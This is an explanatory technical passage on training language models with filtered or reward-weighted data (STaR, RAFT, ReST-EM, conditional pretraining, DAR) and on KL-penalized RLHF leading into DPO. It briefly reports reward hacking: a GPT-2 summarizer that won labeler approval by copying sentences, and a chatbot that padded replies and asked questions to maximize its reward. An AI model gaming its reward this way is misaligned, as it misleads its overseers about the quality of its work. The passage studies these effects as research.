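For a problem with a known answer, the natural reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The target distribution in Dayan and Hinton's proof is the old probability times the reward, divided by the mean reward. Let J(x) be the model's success rate on prompt x. With a reward of 0 or 1, the target becomes

q(y|x) = p(y|x) / J(x) for correct responses, and 0 for all others.

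This is the distribution of the model's responses with the incorrect ones removed. The weighted log-likelihood reduces to the ordinary log-likelihood of the correct responses. Sampling from the model, deleting the failures and fine-tuning on the rest is therefore the 1997 update, apart from sampling error, and the same guarantee applies.

The formula for the size of the improvement gives a striking result here. The variance of a 0/1 reward is J(1 − J), so

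new mean = J × (1 + J(1 − J)/J²) = 1.

After one exact refit, a model would solve every prompt on which it had a nonzero success rate. Real models fall short because they fit a finite sample with parameters shared by all prompts. The training is useful only if it also helps with problems the model has not yet solved, since memorizing answers to the training problems has little value.

The target's distance from the old policy is log(1/J), which is 0.11 nats for a prompt the old policy solves 90% of the time and 3.0 nats for one it solves 5% of the time. No temperature limits the larger change. The exact update also preserves the relative probabilities of the correct responses, so removing failures does not by itself change which correct solutions the model favors.

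### STaR, 2022

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this loop to teach a language model to write out its reasoning. They started from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a dataset of questions with answers but no worked solutions. For their main test, they took ten example solutions from earlier work and edited them slightly. Each round then had four steps:

1. The model sees the examples and writes a solution and an answer for every training question, always choosing the most probable next token.
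2. The researchers keep the solutions that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they show it the correct answer as a hint and ask for a solution that leads there. They keep the successful ones but delete the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided.
4. They fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything they kept, then use the new model for the next round.

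The third step, rationalization, addresses the filter's main limitation. A question has zero weight if the model samples no correct solution to it, so without hints the loop stops improving once the model no longer solves new questions. In expectation-maximization terms, the E-step should sample solutions from the distribution conditioned on success. Showing the model the answer approximates this when ordinary sampling never succeeds. However, the resulting solutions are off-policy because the model had seen the answer when it wrote them.

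On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when given only example solutions and 60.0% when fine-tuned to give the answer directly. STaR raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times as large. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them. A 7-billion-parameter model has since reached 88.8% on GSM8K in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*.

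The filter checks only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning can pass. With five choices per question, a model that guesses passes about 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried making the sampling more random instead of giving hints, but this worsened the results because more solutions were correct by accident. On arithmetic problems, the written-out steps gradually became meaningless. The loop also works only if the model can solve some problems to begin with. It failed with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic.

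### RAFT, ReST and Llama 2, 2023

Many tasks have no correct answer to check, so developers train a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses these scores to filter training data. Its method, reward-ranked fine-tuning, samples K responses to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one, fine-tunes the current model on the kept responses and repeats.

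In the earlier example with three actions, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 2 and 4. If K is 4, the best sample is C whenever C is drawn at least once, which gives C a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. A is the best sample only if all four are A, so its probability falls to 0.06, and B gets the remaining 0.35. The mean reward rises from 1.90 to 3.12. Replacing the reward of 4 with 400 would leave these probabilities unchanged. A larger K makes the selection stricter, so K takes the place of the temperature.

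Selecting responses within each prompt also suits reward models because they are trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt may not be better than a response that scores 2 on another. A single threshold for all prompts would therefore select partly for prompts whose responses generally score high, not just for better responses.

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 112,000 preference comparisons about helpful and harmless answers. Their reward model matched the human choice 75% of the time, so the highest-scoring response was not always the one people would have chosen. They also described an optional penalty that lowers a response's score as it becomes more probable under the current model than under the original. RAFT needs less memory than PPO because it can generate, score and train in separate stages with one model loaded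 at a time, while PPO typically needs four. How RAFT compares with GRPO, a later policy gradient method, depends largely on what happens to the discarded responses.

Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced the same year and applied to machine translation, trains only on responses that score above a threshold. The model generates a large set of responses once, and the researchers then fine-tune it several times on that set, raising the threshold each time. In the three-action example, a threshold of 1.5 removes A and leaves B and C with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, for a mean reward of 2.8. A threshold of 3 leaves only C. Reusing the samples saves computation, but each increase in the threshold leaves fewer examples to train on.

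Meta used best-of-K selection on a much larger scale for the chat version of Llama 2 (2023), under the name rejection sampling. Meta used it alone for the first four rounds of preference training. From the fifth round on, it followed rejection sampling with PPO. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated samples, and the smaller models trained on its responses. At first, each round used samples from the latest model only. The third version then became worse than its predecessors at some tasks, such as writing rhyming verse, so Meta added the best samples from all earlier rounds, much as AWR trains on data from many past policies.

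### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, and the developers sample 100 solutions to each. The filter keeps about 90 solutions to the first problem and 5 to the second. The easy problem, where the model has little left to learn, then supplies about 95% of the training data.

| Rule | Easy problem | Hard problem | Hard problem's share |
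|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct solution | 90 | 5 | 5% |
| Keep at most 10 per problem | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Keep 1 per problem | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Keep all, divide weights by the number kept | 90 × 1/90 | 5 × 1/5 | 50% |

The last rule, per-prompt normalization, corresponds to dividing each weight by J(x), as the formula for q(y|x) requires. MPO does the same by making the weights in each state sum to 1. RAFT achieves it by keeping exactly one response per prompt, and STaR comes close because it generates only one solution per question, or two if it needs a hint.

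Normalization changes the objective as well as the data. Applying the 1997 proof to all prompts together, with unnormalized weights, shows that the average success rate does not fall. Applying it to each prompt separately and averaging the results shows the same for the average logarithm of the success rate. Both objectives are valid, but the second gives more weight to improvement on problems the model rarely solves. Raising the success rate on one problem from 5% to 10% is worth as much as raising it on another from 90% to 95% under the first objective, and about 13 times as much under the second.

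With normalization, however, a single lucky solution to a hard problem can count as much as 90 sound solutions to an easy one. If its reasoning is wrong, the model learns the mistake with full weight, and accidental successes make up the largest share of the kept solutions on hard problems. A cap is a compromise that limits the influence of easy problems without increasing the weight of any single solution.

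In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) tested a strict form of balancing between problems. They generated 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with failed solutions, which their algorithm can also use. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. The method also changed the proportion of failures, so the gain cannot be credited to balancing alone. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, it helped less in the early rounds, when correct solutions were scarce and discarding any of them did more harm.

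### ReST-EM, 2023

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified ReST to a binary reward and derived the resulting method, ReST-EM, from expectation-maximization. They tested it on Google's PaLM 2 language models with 7,500 training problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark. They checked math solutions against stored answers and programs against test cases.

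In the E-step, the current model generates 32 solutions to each math problem or 64 to each programming problem. A filter removes the incorrect ones, and a cap limits the rest to 10 per problem. For a math problem solved 90% of the time, the cap reduces about 29 correct solutions to 10. A math problem solved 5% of the time yields 1.6 correct solutions on average and has a 19% chance of yielding none. The cap lowers the ratio between the two from 18 to about 6. The paper's derivation treats a single prompt and normalizes its target, whereas the training objective sums over all prompts without dividing by their success rates, so the cap partly compensates for the missing normalization.

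The M-step fits the model to the remaining solutions by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Each round starts from the base model, as in STaR, whereas ReST continues from the latest model. The two choices gave similar results on APPS, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Restarting prevents small unwanted changes from building up over the rounds, so the model stays closer to its original abilities.

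Restarting from the base model weakens one part of the 1997 guarantee. A fit that stops early is certain to help only if it started from the policy that generated the samples. If it started from the base model instead, it may end up farther from the target than the previous round's model was.

ReST-EM raised test accuracy on MATH by 5.9 percentage points for the small PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the large one. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Yuan and colleagues had earlier run a single round of the same procedure on GSM8K, calling it rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and found that larger models benefited less. Singh and colleagues, who tested ReST-EM on harder problems, found that larger models benefited more.

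The model's own solutions worked better as training data than human-written ones, even when the researchers used only one solution per problem for about 5,000 problems. The model's ability to produce more solutions therefore does not fully explain the difference. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write. In terms of the proof, the model's own correct solutions are samples from the target q, unlike the human solutions.

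More rounds helped on MATH but not on APPS. With the large model, accuracy on MATH was 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. One round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the same target, while a new round lets the improved model solve problems for which it had previously found no correct solutions. On APPS, accuracy fell in the second round even though performance on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, because APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH.

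The benefits also varied with difficulty and were largest for math problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The easiest problems had little room for improvement, and those solved less than 25% of the time supplied the fewest examples. This pattern is expected from a filter that keeps only correct solutions, though harder problems may simply be harder to learn.

### What repetition does to diversity

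A model that solves more problems on its first attempt may have become less likely to find rare solutions. Researchers check for this by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single sample is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct.

Average pass@1 and pass@50 can move in opposite directions. If training on mostly easy examples raises the success rate on an easy problem from 90% to 99% but lowers it on a hard one from 5% to 2%, average pass@1 rises from 47.5% to 50.5%. But the chance of solving the hard problem at least once in 50 attempts falls from 92% to 64%, which lowers average pass@50 from 96% to 82%.

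This loss comes from sampling. In exact form, the correctness filter preserves the proportions among correct solutions and never lowers a success rate. But suppose 80% of the correct solutions to a problem use one method and 20% use another. If the filter keeps ten solutions, there is an 11% chance that none uses the second method, and a model fitted exactly to those ten would never use it. On average, each such round reduces the chance that two random correct solutions use different methods by a tenth, leaving 35% of the original chance after ten rounds. Biologists call this process genetic drift, and it happens even when both methods are equally good. Best-of-K selection with a reward model adds a stronger pressure, because it selects some acceptable responses over others in every round.

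Singh and colleagues compared pass@k for the large PaLM 2 model before and after ReST-EM. It was higher after training at every k they tested, so the training had not merely concentrated on solutions the model already found easily. The gap was usually largest at k = 1 and narrower for larger k. When they took the most common answer among 64 samples, accuracy on MATH rose from 44.0% to 48.8%, a gain of 4.8 points, compared with 6.3 points for a single answer. Much of the improvement therefore came from making correct solutions more frequent, but some of it was new ability.

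ReST-EM ran for only a few rounds, sampled many solutions per problem, capped the number kept for easy problems and restarted from the base model each round, all of which slow the loss of diversity. Its result does not show that diversity would be preserved equally well in a loop that keeps one response per prompt and continues training the latest model over many rounds.

### Filtering in current training

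By 2025, reinforcement learning on fresh samples had become the main method for improving reasoning, and filtering had taken a supporting role, turning the output of one training stage into data for the next. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, is a well-documented example. Its developers first trained a model with reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. They then sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept the correct ones, which gave them about 600,000 examples. After adding about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, they fine-tuned the base model on the mixture and ran a further stage of reinforcement learning. STaR and ReST-EM also restart from the base model, but DeepSeek-R1 relies mainly on a policy gradient method to find better solutions.

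The same 800,000 examples were also used to train smaller models from other families, without reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues had found in 2023 that the small PaLM 2 model learned more from the large model's filtered solutions than from its own. The large model solved more of the problems, so more of them stayed in the training data. Training on another model's solutions is filtered behavior cloning in the original robotic sense, with a stronger model as the demonstrator. It is not self-training, and the 1997 guarantee does not apply, because the samples come from a different policy.

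## Weighting text by reward compared with conditioning on it

Filtering discards failed responses, along with anything useful the model could have learned from them. In conditional training, developers instead label each example by quality, train the model on all of them by ordinary supervised learning, and supply the good label when they use the model. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with filtering and with two methods from robotics that kept their original names, reward-weighted regression (RWR) and AWR. Conditional training did best overall, and both robotics methods did poorly.

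### Two routes to one distribution

Weighting and conditioning are closely related. In the mapping to expectation-maximization, the target of a refit was the old policy conditioned on success. With a good label in place of success, the target is

p(y|good) = p(y) P(good|y) / P(good).

Conditioning the model on a good label gives the tilted policy if the chance of that label, P(good|y), is proportional to exp(reward/β). It gives the filter's target if P(good|y) is 1 when the reward is above a threshold and 0 when it is below. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment in general as Bayesian inference that starts from a pretrained model and conditions it on evidence about human preferences.

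With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, the two methods would therefore produce the same policy. In practice, they use the training data differently. A weighted model learns a single distribution, and examples with small weights have little effect on it. A conditional model learns a distribution for each label, so it can give bad examples the same weight as good ones. These distributions share the network's parameters, so training on a rude but grammatical sentence labelled bad can improve the model's grammar without making its output under the good label ruder.

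### The pretraining experiment

Korbak and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter language models from scratch, each on 3.32 billion tokens. They set three tasks and automatically scored every sentence or line of code.

| Task | Training text | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents, mostly from the web | Minus the probability that the sentence is toxic, according to a classifier |
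| Personal data | The same kind of documents | Minus the number of names, addresses and similar details per character |
| Python style | 1.5 million Python files | Minus the number of style-guide violations per character |

Standard likelihood training does not use these scores. Filtering removes documents whose average reward is below a threshold and repeats the rest until the model has seen the same number of tokens. Conditional training puts a good or bad marker before each sentence or line. Unlikelihood training raises the probability of each token in good segments and lowers it in bad ones.

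For RWR, Korbak and colleagues treated each sentence or line xᵢ as an action and the preceding text as the situation. The model maximizes

Σᵢ exp( R(xᵢ)/β ) log π(xᵢ | preceding text),

where R is the reward. For AWR they worked with single tokens and maximized

c Σᵢⱼ exp( (R(xᵢ) − Vᵢⱼ)/β ) log π(xᵢⱼ | preceding text) − (1 − c) Σᵢⱼ (Vᵢⱼ − R(xᵢ))².

Here xᵢⱼ is token j of sentence i, Vᵢⱼ is the reward the model predicts for the sentence at that token, and c balances the two parts of the objective. A single extra layer on top of the language model makes this prediction.

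Once a sentence contains an insult, the token-level baseline, if accurate, is already low, so the remaining tokens have an advantage close to zero and a weight close to 1. AWR therefore trains the model on them almost as strongly as on harmless text. This is reasonable for a robot, because later actions should not be penalized for an earlier mistake, but a language model that is supposed to avoid toxic text gains little from learning how a toxic sentence continues.

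### Where each method landed

The researchers drew 4,096 unprompted samples from each trained model and scored them with the same tools that had supplied the rewards. They measured general ability mainly by the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, to the trained model. For Python, they used a version of GPT-3 specialized for code.

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with plain training and 0.0011 with conditional training. Conditional training was also the only method with one of the best trade-offs between score and divergence from GPT-3 on all three tasks. Filtering scored best on Python style, but it diverged most from GPT-3 on that task and on personal data. Unlikelihood training cut toxicity substantially but helped only slightly on the other tasks. RWR and AWR scored slightly better than plain training but diverged clearly more from GPT-3.

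Conditional training was also more robust when another language model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output. After ten rounds, its scores on toxicity and personal data were up to ten times lower than those of plain training. But every model's scores were still rising, so none was safe from a persistent attacker.

Adding labels from the start of training also helped. On personal data, where lower scores are better, a model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels were added only for the second half of training and 0.0023 when they were added only for the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues suggest that good behavior is easier to learn from the start than bad behavior is to unlearn, although they call the evidence for this circumstantial.

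*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* attributes the success of conditional training to its use of the whole corpus. The model has to predict undesirable text as well as good text, so it learns from both, but it reproduces only the good kind when given the good label. The paper's online summary, which has the same title, describes this as separating learning representations from generating text. It also compares conditional training to quantilization, which means choosing at random among the top few percent of options instead of always taking the best one. Neither text gives a specific reason for the weak results of RWR and AWR.

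### Testing the explanation

Filtering is the obvious test case because it actually removes text. The table shows results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model after pretraining. GLUE measures what a model has learned, regardless of the kind of text it tends to produce. The last column omits batch sizes because every method used 64.

| Method | Batch size, toxicity | GLUE, toxicity | GLUE, personal data |
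|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 64 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 64 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 64 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 64 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 1,024 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 1,024 | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| No pretraining | – | 53.4 | 53.4 |

Filtering lost about one point, which fits the explanation but is not much more than the variation between repeated runs. RWR's large drop on toxicity does not fit, because RWR discards nothing. A more likely cause is its batch size, which was 16 times as large. With the same total number of tokens, RWR made a sixteenth as many updates at the same learning rate as plain training, so its model may have been undertrained. On personal data, where the batch sizes were equal, AWR scored slightly above plain training and RWR scored two points below it, a difference within the spread of RWR's runs. RWR and AWR also matched or beat conditional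 training on the programming test HumanEval.

The temperature, β, probably explains why RWR hardly reduced toxicity; the batch size does not. Korbak and colleagues selected β = 1 for this task. The reward lies between −1 and 0, so the weights lie between 0.37 and 1, and even the most toxic sentence counts for more than a third as much as a harmless one. For the personal data task, they selected β = 10. A 100-character sentence with two names then has a reward of −0.02 and a weight of 0.998. With weights like these, RWR is almost the same as plain training.

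If the sentences in the corpus were about as toxic as the plain model's samples, which averaged 0.0141, and each sample is treated as a single sentence, an exact fit to these weights at β = 1 would lower the average to about 0.005 at best. That best case requires every sentence to be either completely toxic or completely harmless. Even then, reaching 0.0011 would require a temperature below about 0.4.

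The experiment compared a strong selection by label with a very weak selection by weight. In the discussion below the same online summary, the team replied that about 5% of sentences were labeled good. This must refer to toxicity, because on the other tasks every segment without a detected violation counted as good. Keeping 5% of sentences puts the target 3.0 nats from the data, whereas the weights at β = 1 move it by less than 0.01 nats.

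A fairer test would lower the temperature. At β = 0.1, a completely toxic sentence would have a weight of 0.00005, and a sentence with a toxicity of 0.001 would keep 99% of its weight. Korbak and colleagues chose their settings using both the scores and the divergence from GPT-3, so they may have tried lower temperatures and rejected them. The paper reports testing different label thresholds but not different temperatures.

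### Why a fixed corpus makes weighting harder

A mild temperature was less of a problem in robot learning because researchers repeated the refit on new samples. At β = 1, three exact rounds would reduce the weight of a completely toxic sentence to 0.05 times that of a harmless one. Pretraining on a fixed corpus applies the weights only once, since more passes over the same text just bring the model closer to the same target.

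The effect of a positive weight also depends on where the sample came from. When the current policy drew the samples, weighting them equally changes nothing on average, because the policy already produces them in those proportions. Only differences from the average weight matter, so a response with a below-average weight becomes less likely. An untrained language model, by contrast, assigns almost no probability to any sentence in its training corpus, so a toxic sentence with a weight of 0.37 still becomes far more likely than it was at the start. The low weight only slows the increase.

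The flaw that BitFlip revealed in AWR applies here too, because a long passage of web text almost never occurs twice in the corpus and so usually has only one continuation. A model with 124 million parameters cannot memorize billions of tokens, which limits the problem. A larger model that makes several passes over its data would be more vulnerable. Unlikelihood training avoids the problem by lowering the probability of bad text, and later methods use negative weights for the same purpose. Conditional training avoids it by associating the bad continuation with the bad label.

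### Conditioning in robot learning

Roboticists had developed conditional training for their own problems. Three of the four researchers behind AWR proposed reward-conditioned policies in 2019, the year they published AWR, and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a similar approach, upside-down reinforcement learning. *Decision Transformer* popularized the idea in 2021. It trains a sequence model on returns, states and actions, then gives it a high target return to generate actions. Korbak and colleagues cite this work as the counterpart of their own method.

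A return is a less reliable label than a toxicity score because it partly reflects luck, as in Murphy's lottery example. Labeling actions by their advantage reduces this problem because the advantage measures the outcome relative to what is expected from that state.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied advantage labels to a large robot model at the company Physical Intelligence. The model controls two arms based on camera images and a written instruction. It was meant to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso.

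A person marks each of the robot's attempts as a success or a failure. A separate value network learns to predict the number of time steps left until success, with a large penalty for failure. The advantage of an action measures how much progress the robot made over the next 50 steps compared with this prediction. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the training text for the action contains the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label. In use, the robot always receives the positive label, so it does not need the value network.

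During training the researchers leave out the label 30% of the time, so the model also learns the unlabeled policy. They can then sharpen the selection without retraining, by sampling from

π(a|s) ( π(a|good, s) / π(a|s) )ᵏ,

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting k = 1 gives the ordinary conditional policy. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to the probability that the action earns a good label, so raising k has a similar effect to lowering the temperature. Amin and colleagues found values between 1.5 and 2.5 useful in some cases, but high values could make the robot's movements too aggressive. They relied mainly on the label threshold instead.

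Practice on the robots more than doubled successful tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry, compared with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The failure rate fell by about half. Like STaR and ReST-EM, the method restarts each round from the pretrained model to avoid drift.

### The comparison with AWR and PPO

Amin and colleagues rejected AWR in advance, arguing that it discards or heavily downweights much of the data and so amounts to filtered imitation. In the pretraining experiment, by contrast, the weights were too similar to remove any data. Both problems come from the temperature, because a high one makes the model learn from bad examples almost as strongly as from good ones, while a low one leaves it few examples to learn from.

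A low temperature puts most of the weight on a few examples, which makes averages less precise. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many equally weighted examples would give similar precision. If advantages follow a normal distribution, exponential weights that move the target 2.3 nats from the data distribution reduce the effective sample size to 1% of the data. Keeping only the top 10% of examples moves the target just as far but leaves 10% of the data. The exponential target has a higher average advantage, but it is much harder to fit from a limited dataset. Conditioning on a reward label can select as strongly as the filter while still training the network on every example.

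Amin and colleagues compared advantage conditioning, AWR and PPO by using each to train a robot to fold T-shirts and shorts from the same recorded data. AWR and PPO both produced far fewer successful folds per hour than advantage conditioning, and neither clearly improved on the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The robot trained with AWR succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. PPO needed a very tight limit on policy change to remain stable, which also limited what it could learn.

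The comparison favors conditioning. The conditional policy started from a model that had already learned to use advantage labels on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, while AWR and PPO started from a version without this training. Amin and colleagues report that pretraining with advantage labels leads to better policies even after ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations, so part of the gap may come from the starting point. The shared data came from earlier rounds of advantage conditioning. The researchers say this slightly helped the alternatives, because the data were better than those methods could have collected, but PPO learns poorly from old data produced by another policy.

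The strength of selection probably mattered too. For most tasks the researchers set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's attempts counted as positive, but for T-shirts and shorts they lowered the share to about 10%. Policies trained on the demonstrations were reliable but slow on this task, and the stricter threshold favored fast actions. AWR stayed close to the slow demonstrations, as it would have if its weights were mild, but the paper gives no temperature or weight cap for it.

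For a 2026 conference version of the paper, Amin and colleagues also tried removing the robot's own attempts from the training data, and performance fell. This shows that the attempts were useful, but not that the bad ones were. Training on the positive actions alone would have tested that, but neither version includes this comparison. In the conference version, they acknowledge that the threshold and the labeling of corrections worked in practice but still need systematic tests.

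### A later import: Direct Advantage Regression

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, returned to exponential weights for language models and got much better results. Their method, DAR, extends AWR and differs from the pretraining experiment in nearly every respect that matters for weighting. The model is already fluent from supervised fine-tuning. At each step it writes several responses to a prompt, and another language model scores them. DAR then takes one gradient step on the weighted responses before drawing new ones.

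The baseline is the average score of the responses to the same prompt, so DAR needs no value network. DAR also divides the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch, which gives the temperature the same effect whatever the scale of the scores. At a temperature of 1, a response one standard deviation above average receives 7.4 times the weight of one that is one standard deviation below. The tiny rewards in the personal-data task could not have produced nearly equal weights under this rule.

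DAR maximizes the advantage minus two penalties. One has price α and limits the divergence from a reference model, the frozen model from which training started. The other has price β and limits the divergence from the current policy. The resulting weight is

w = ( π_ref(y|x) / π_old(y|x) )^(α/(α+β)) · exp( A/(α+β) ),

where A is the normalized advantage. The first factor lowers the weight of responses that have become more likely than they were under the reference model. If the two prices are equal and a response is now twice as likely as before, its weight falls by a factor of 0.71. DAR caps the product of the two factors, whereas AWR caps only the exponential.

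The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4-Turbo preferred to a reference response. RLOO is a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Online DPO learns from comparisons between pairs of new responses rather than from scores.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAR | 98.3 | 92.7 | 85.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of several responses | 98.1 | 88.3 | 84.4 |
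| RLOO | 80.2 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| PPO | 65.9 | 72.9 | 82.2 |
| Online DPO | 78.5 | 89.8 | 83.6 |

DAR did best on all three tasks, but the comparison with PPO is weak evidence. On summaries, PPO did no better than a version of DPO trained on a fixed dataset, which suggests that PPO was not working well. Fine-tuning on the best response is a more informative comparison because it also uses fresh samples and supervised learning but has no exponential weights. It nearly equaled DAR on summaries, though its summaries were much longer, averaging 409 characters against 250. On helpfulness, DAR led it by 4.4 points. Fresh samples and comparing scores within the same prompt thus seem to account for much of DAR's success, and the exponential weights for a smaller part. Because He and colleagues did not test conditional training, their results do not settle whether weighting or conditioning works better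 once a model can generate its own data.

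## Direct Preference Optimization and the KL-penalized objective

DAR's penalty for leaving a frozen reference model comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a language model on people's judgments. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model π then learns to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

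where the average runs over prompts x and over responses y that π itself generates. As in REPS, β is the price of divergence. But REPS measures divergence from the latest policy, so a series of small updates can carry the policy as far as the rewards lead. In RLHF the reference usually stays fixed. In the three-action example, C eventually takes over under REPS. With a fixed reference and β = 2, its probability stops at 0.474, because any further move costs more in divergence than it gains in reward.

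### From melodies to language models

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, introduced the frozen reference to improve a network that composed melodies by predicting the next note. Its tunes wandered and had no consistent theme. Rules of music theory could serve as a reward, but they describe only part of what makes a melody pleasant, and a network trained on them alone could forget what it had learned from real music. The researchers therefore kept a frozen copy p of the network and trained a second one, π, to maximize the sum over notes of

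r/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s).

The second term favors notes that are likely under the original network, and the third keeps the choices varied. On average, these two terms add up to the negative KL divergence from p. The temperature is c. Listeners rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's.

The objective came from KL-control, a branch of control theory that Emanuel Todorov, Hilbert Kappen, Konrad Rawlik and others had developed. Jaques and colleagues cited REPS as an example of a different approach, which uses the previous policy as the reference.

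Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They used 14,232 recorded exchanges between people and earlier chatbots, and rewarded signs of a good conversation, such as cheerful replies, laughter and questions. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and made each reply as long as the limit allowed, often in nonsensical phrases. Paid crowd workers rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales, and the ratings totalled 11.9 without the penalty and between 14.0 and 14.7 with it. The penalized chatbots also drew more positive reactions than the pre-trained model, but did not receive higher quality ratings. The penalty thus seems to have preserved quality that the reward would otherwise have reduced.

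In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) combined the penalty from this work with a learned reward model, PPO and a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave three reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model's output varied, it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable, and in some tasks it is part of the goal. When labelers judged only whether a story continuation was cheerful, for example, the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

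The KL penalty cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, even though it mostly copied whole sentences. The researchers suspected that some labelers had checked for copied text as a quick way to judge accuracy.

They also noted that the optimal policy under the penalized objective is the original model with each continuation's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then renormalized. To estimate the highest reward possible at a given divergence, they drew many continuations from the original model and weighted them by exp(r/β). Reward-weighted regression uses the same weights for training, but they used them only as a benchmark for PPO. PPO fell well short of the estimate after 2 million training samples and came much closer with more training.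 At large divergences, the estimate required more samples than they could draw.

### The reference model as a prior

For a single prompt, a little algebra turns the penalized objective into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*),

where π* is the tilted policy and Z its normalizer. The first term does not depend on π, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the divergence from π*. In the example with β = 2, the reference policy scores 1.90, a policy that always chooses C scores 0.78, and the tilted policy scores 2.27.

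Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted the reference model as a prior distribution over responses, exp(r/β) as the evidence supplied by the reward, and the tilted policy as the posterior. This is the same construction as in the mapping to expectation-maximization, with success probability proportional to exp(r/β) and the reference model in place of the old policy. RLHF is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the nearest distribution a model can express.

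On this view, choosing the target and approximating it are separate problems. Reinforcement learning approximates the target π* by minimizing KL(π‖π*), while weighted regression minimizes KL(π*‖π). Rejection sampling draws from a target without any training. A poor result may come from a reward that doesn't capture what people want or from a method that doesn't reach the right target, and these problems need different fixes.

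Korbak and colleagues questioned whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. Maximizing reward without a penalty makes a model collapse onto its highest-scoring responses, even if the reward is perfect. Methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution work well even when they do not correspond to maximizing any reward. They concluded that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes such a divergence. Korbak later treated RLHF as a special case of matching a model to a target distribution.

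The argument justifies including the penalty in the objective, but the Bayesian form does not prevent collapse by itself. As β approaches zero, the posterior still concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. The remaining variety depends on the developer's choice of β, and the paper acknowledges that its view offers little guidance on such settings.

It also does not explain the observation that, during RLHF, the reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The tilted policy explains at least part of this pattern, because the approximation for small KL limits in REPS already has the same form. The approximation is exact at any KL divergence if the rewards under the reference model are normally distributed.

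### Deriving DPO

The tilted policy is hard to use directly because Z(x) sums over every possible response to a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train a model toward it without computing Z(x), training a separate reward model or generating samples during training. The derivation of their method, DPO, starts from

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

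Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Any policy therefore defines a reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. RLHF usually fits its reward model with the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which sets the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ at

σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

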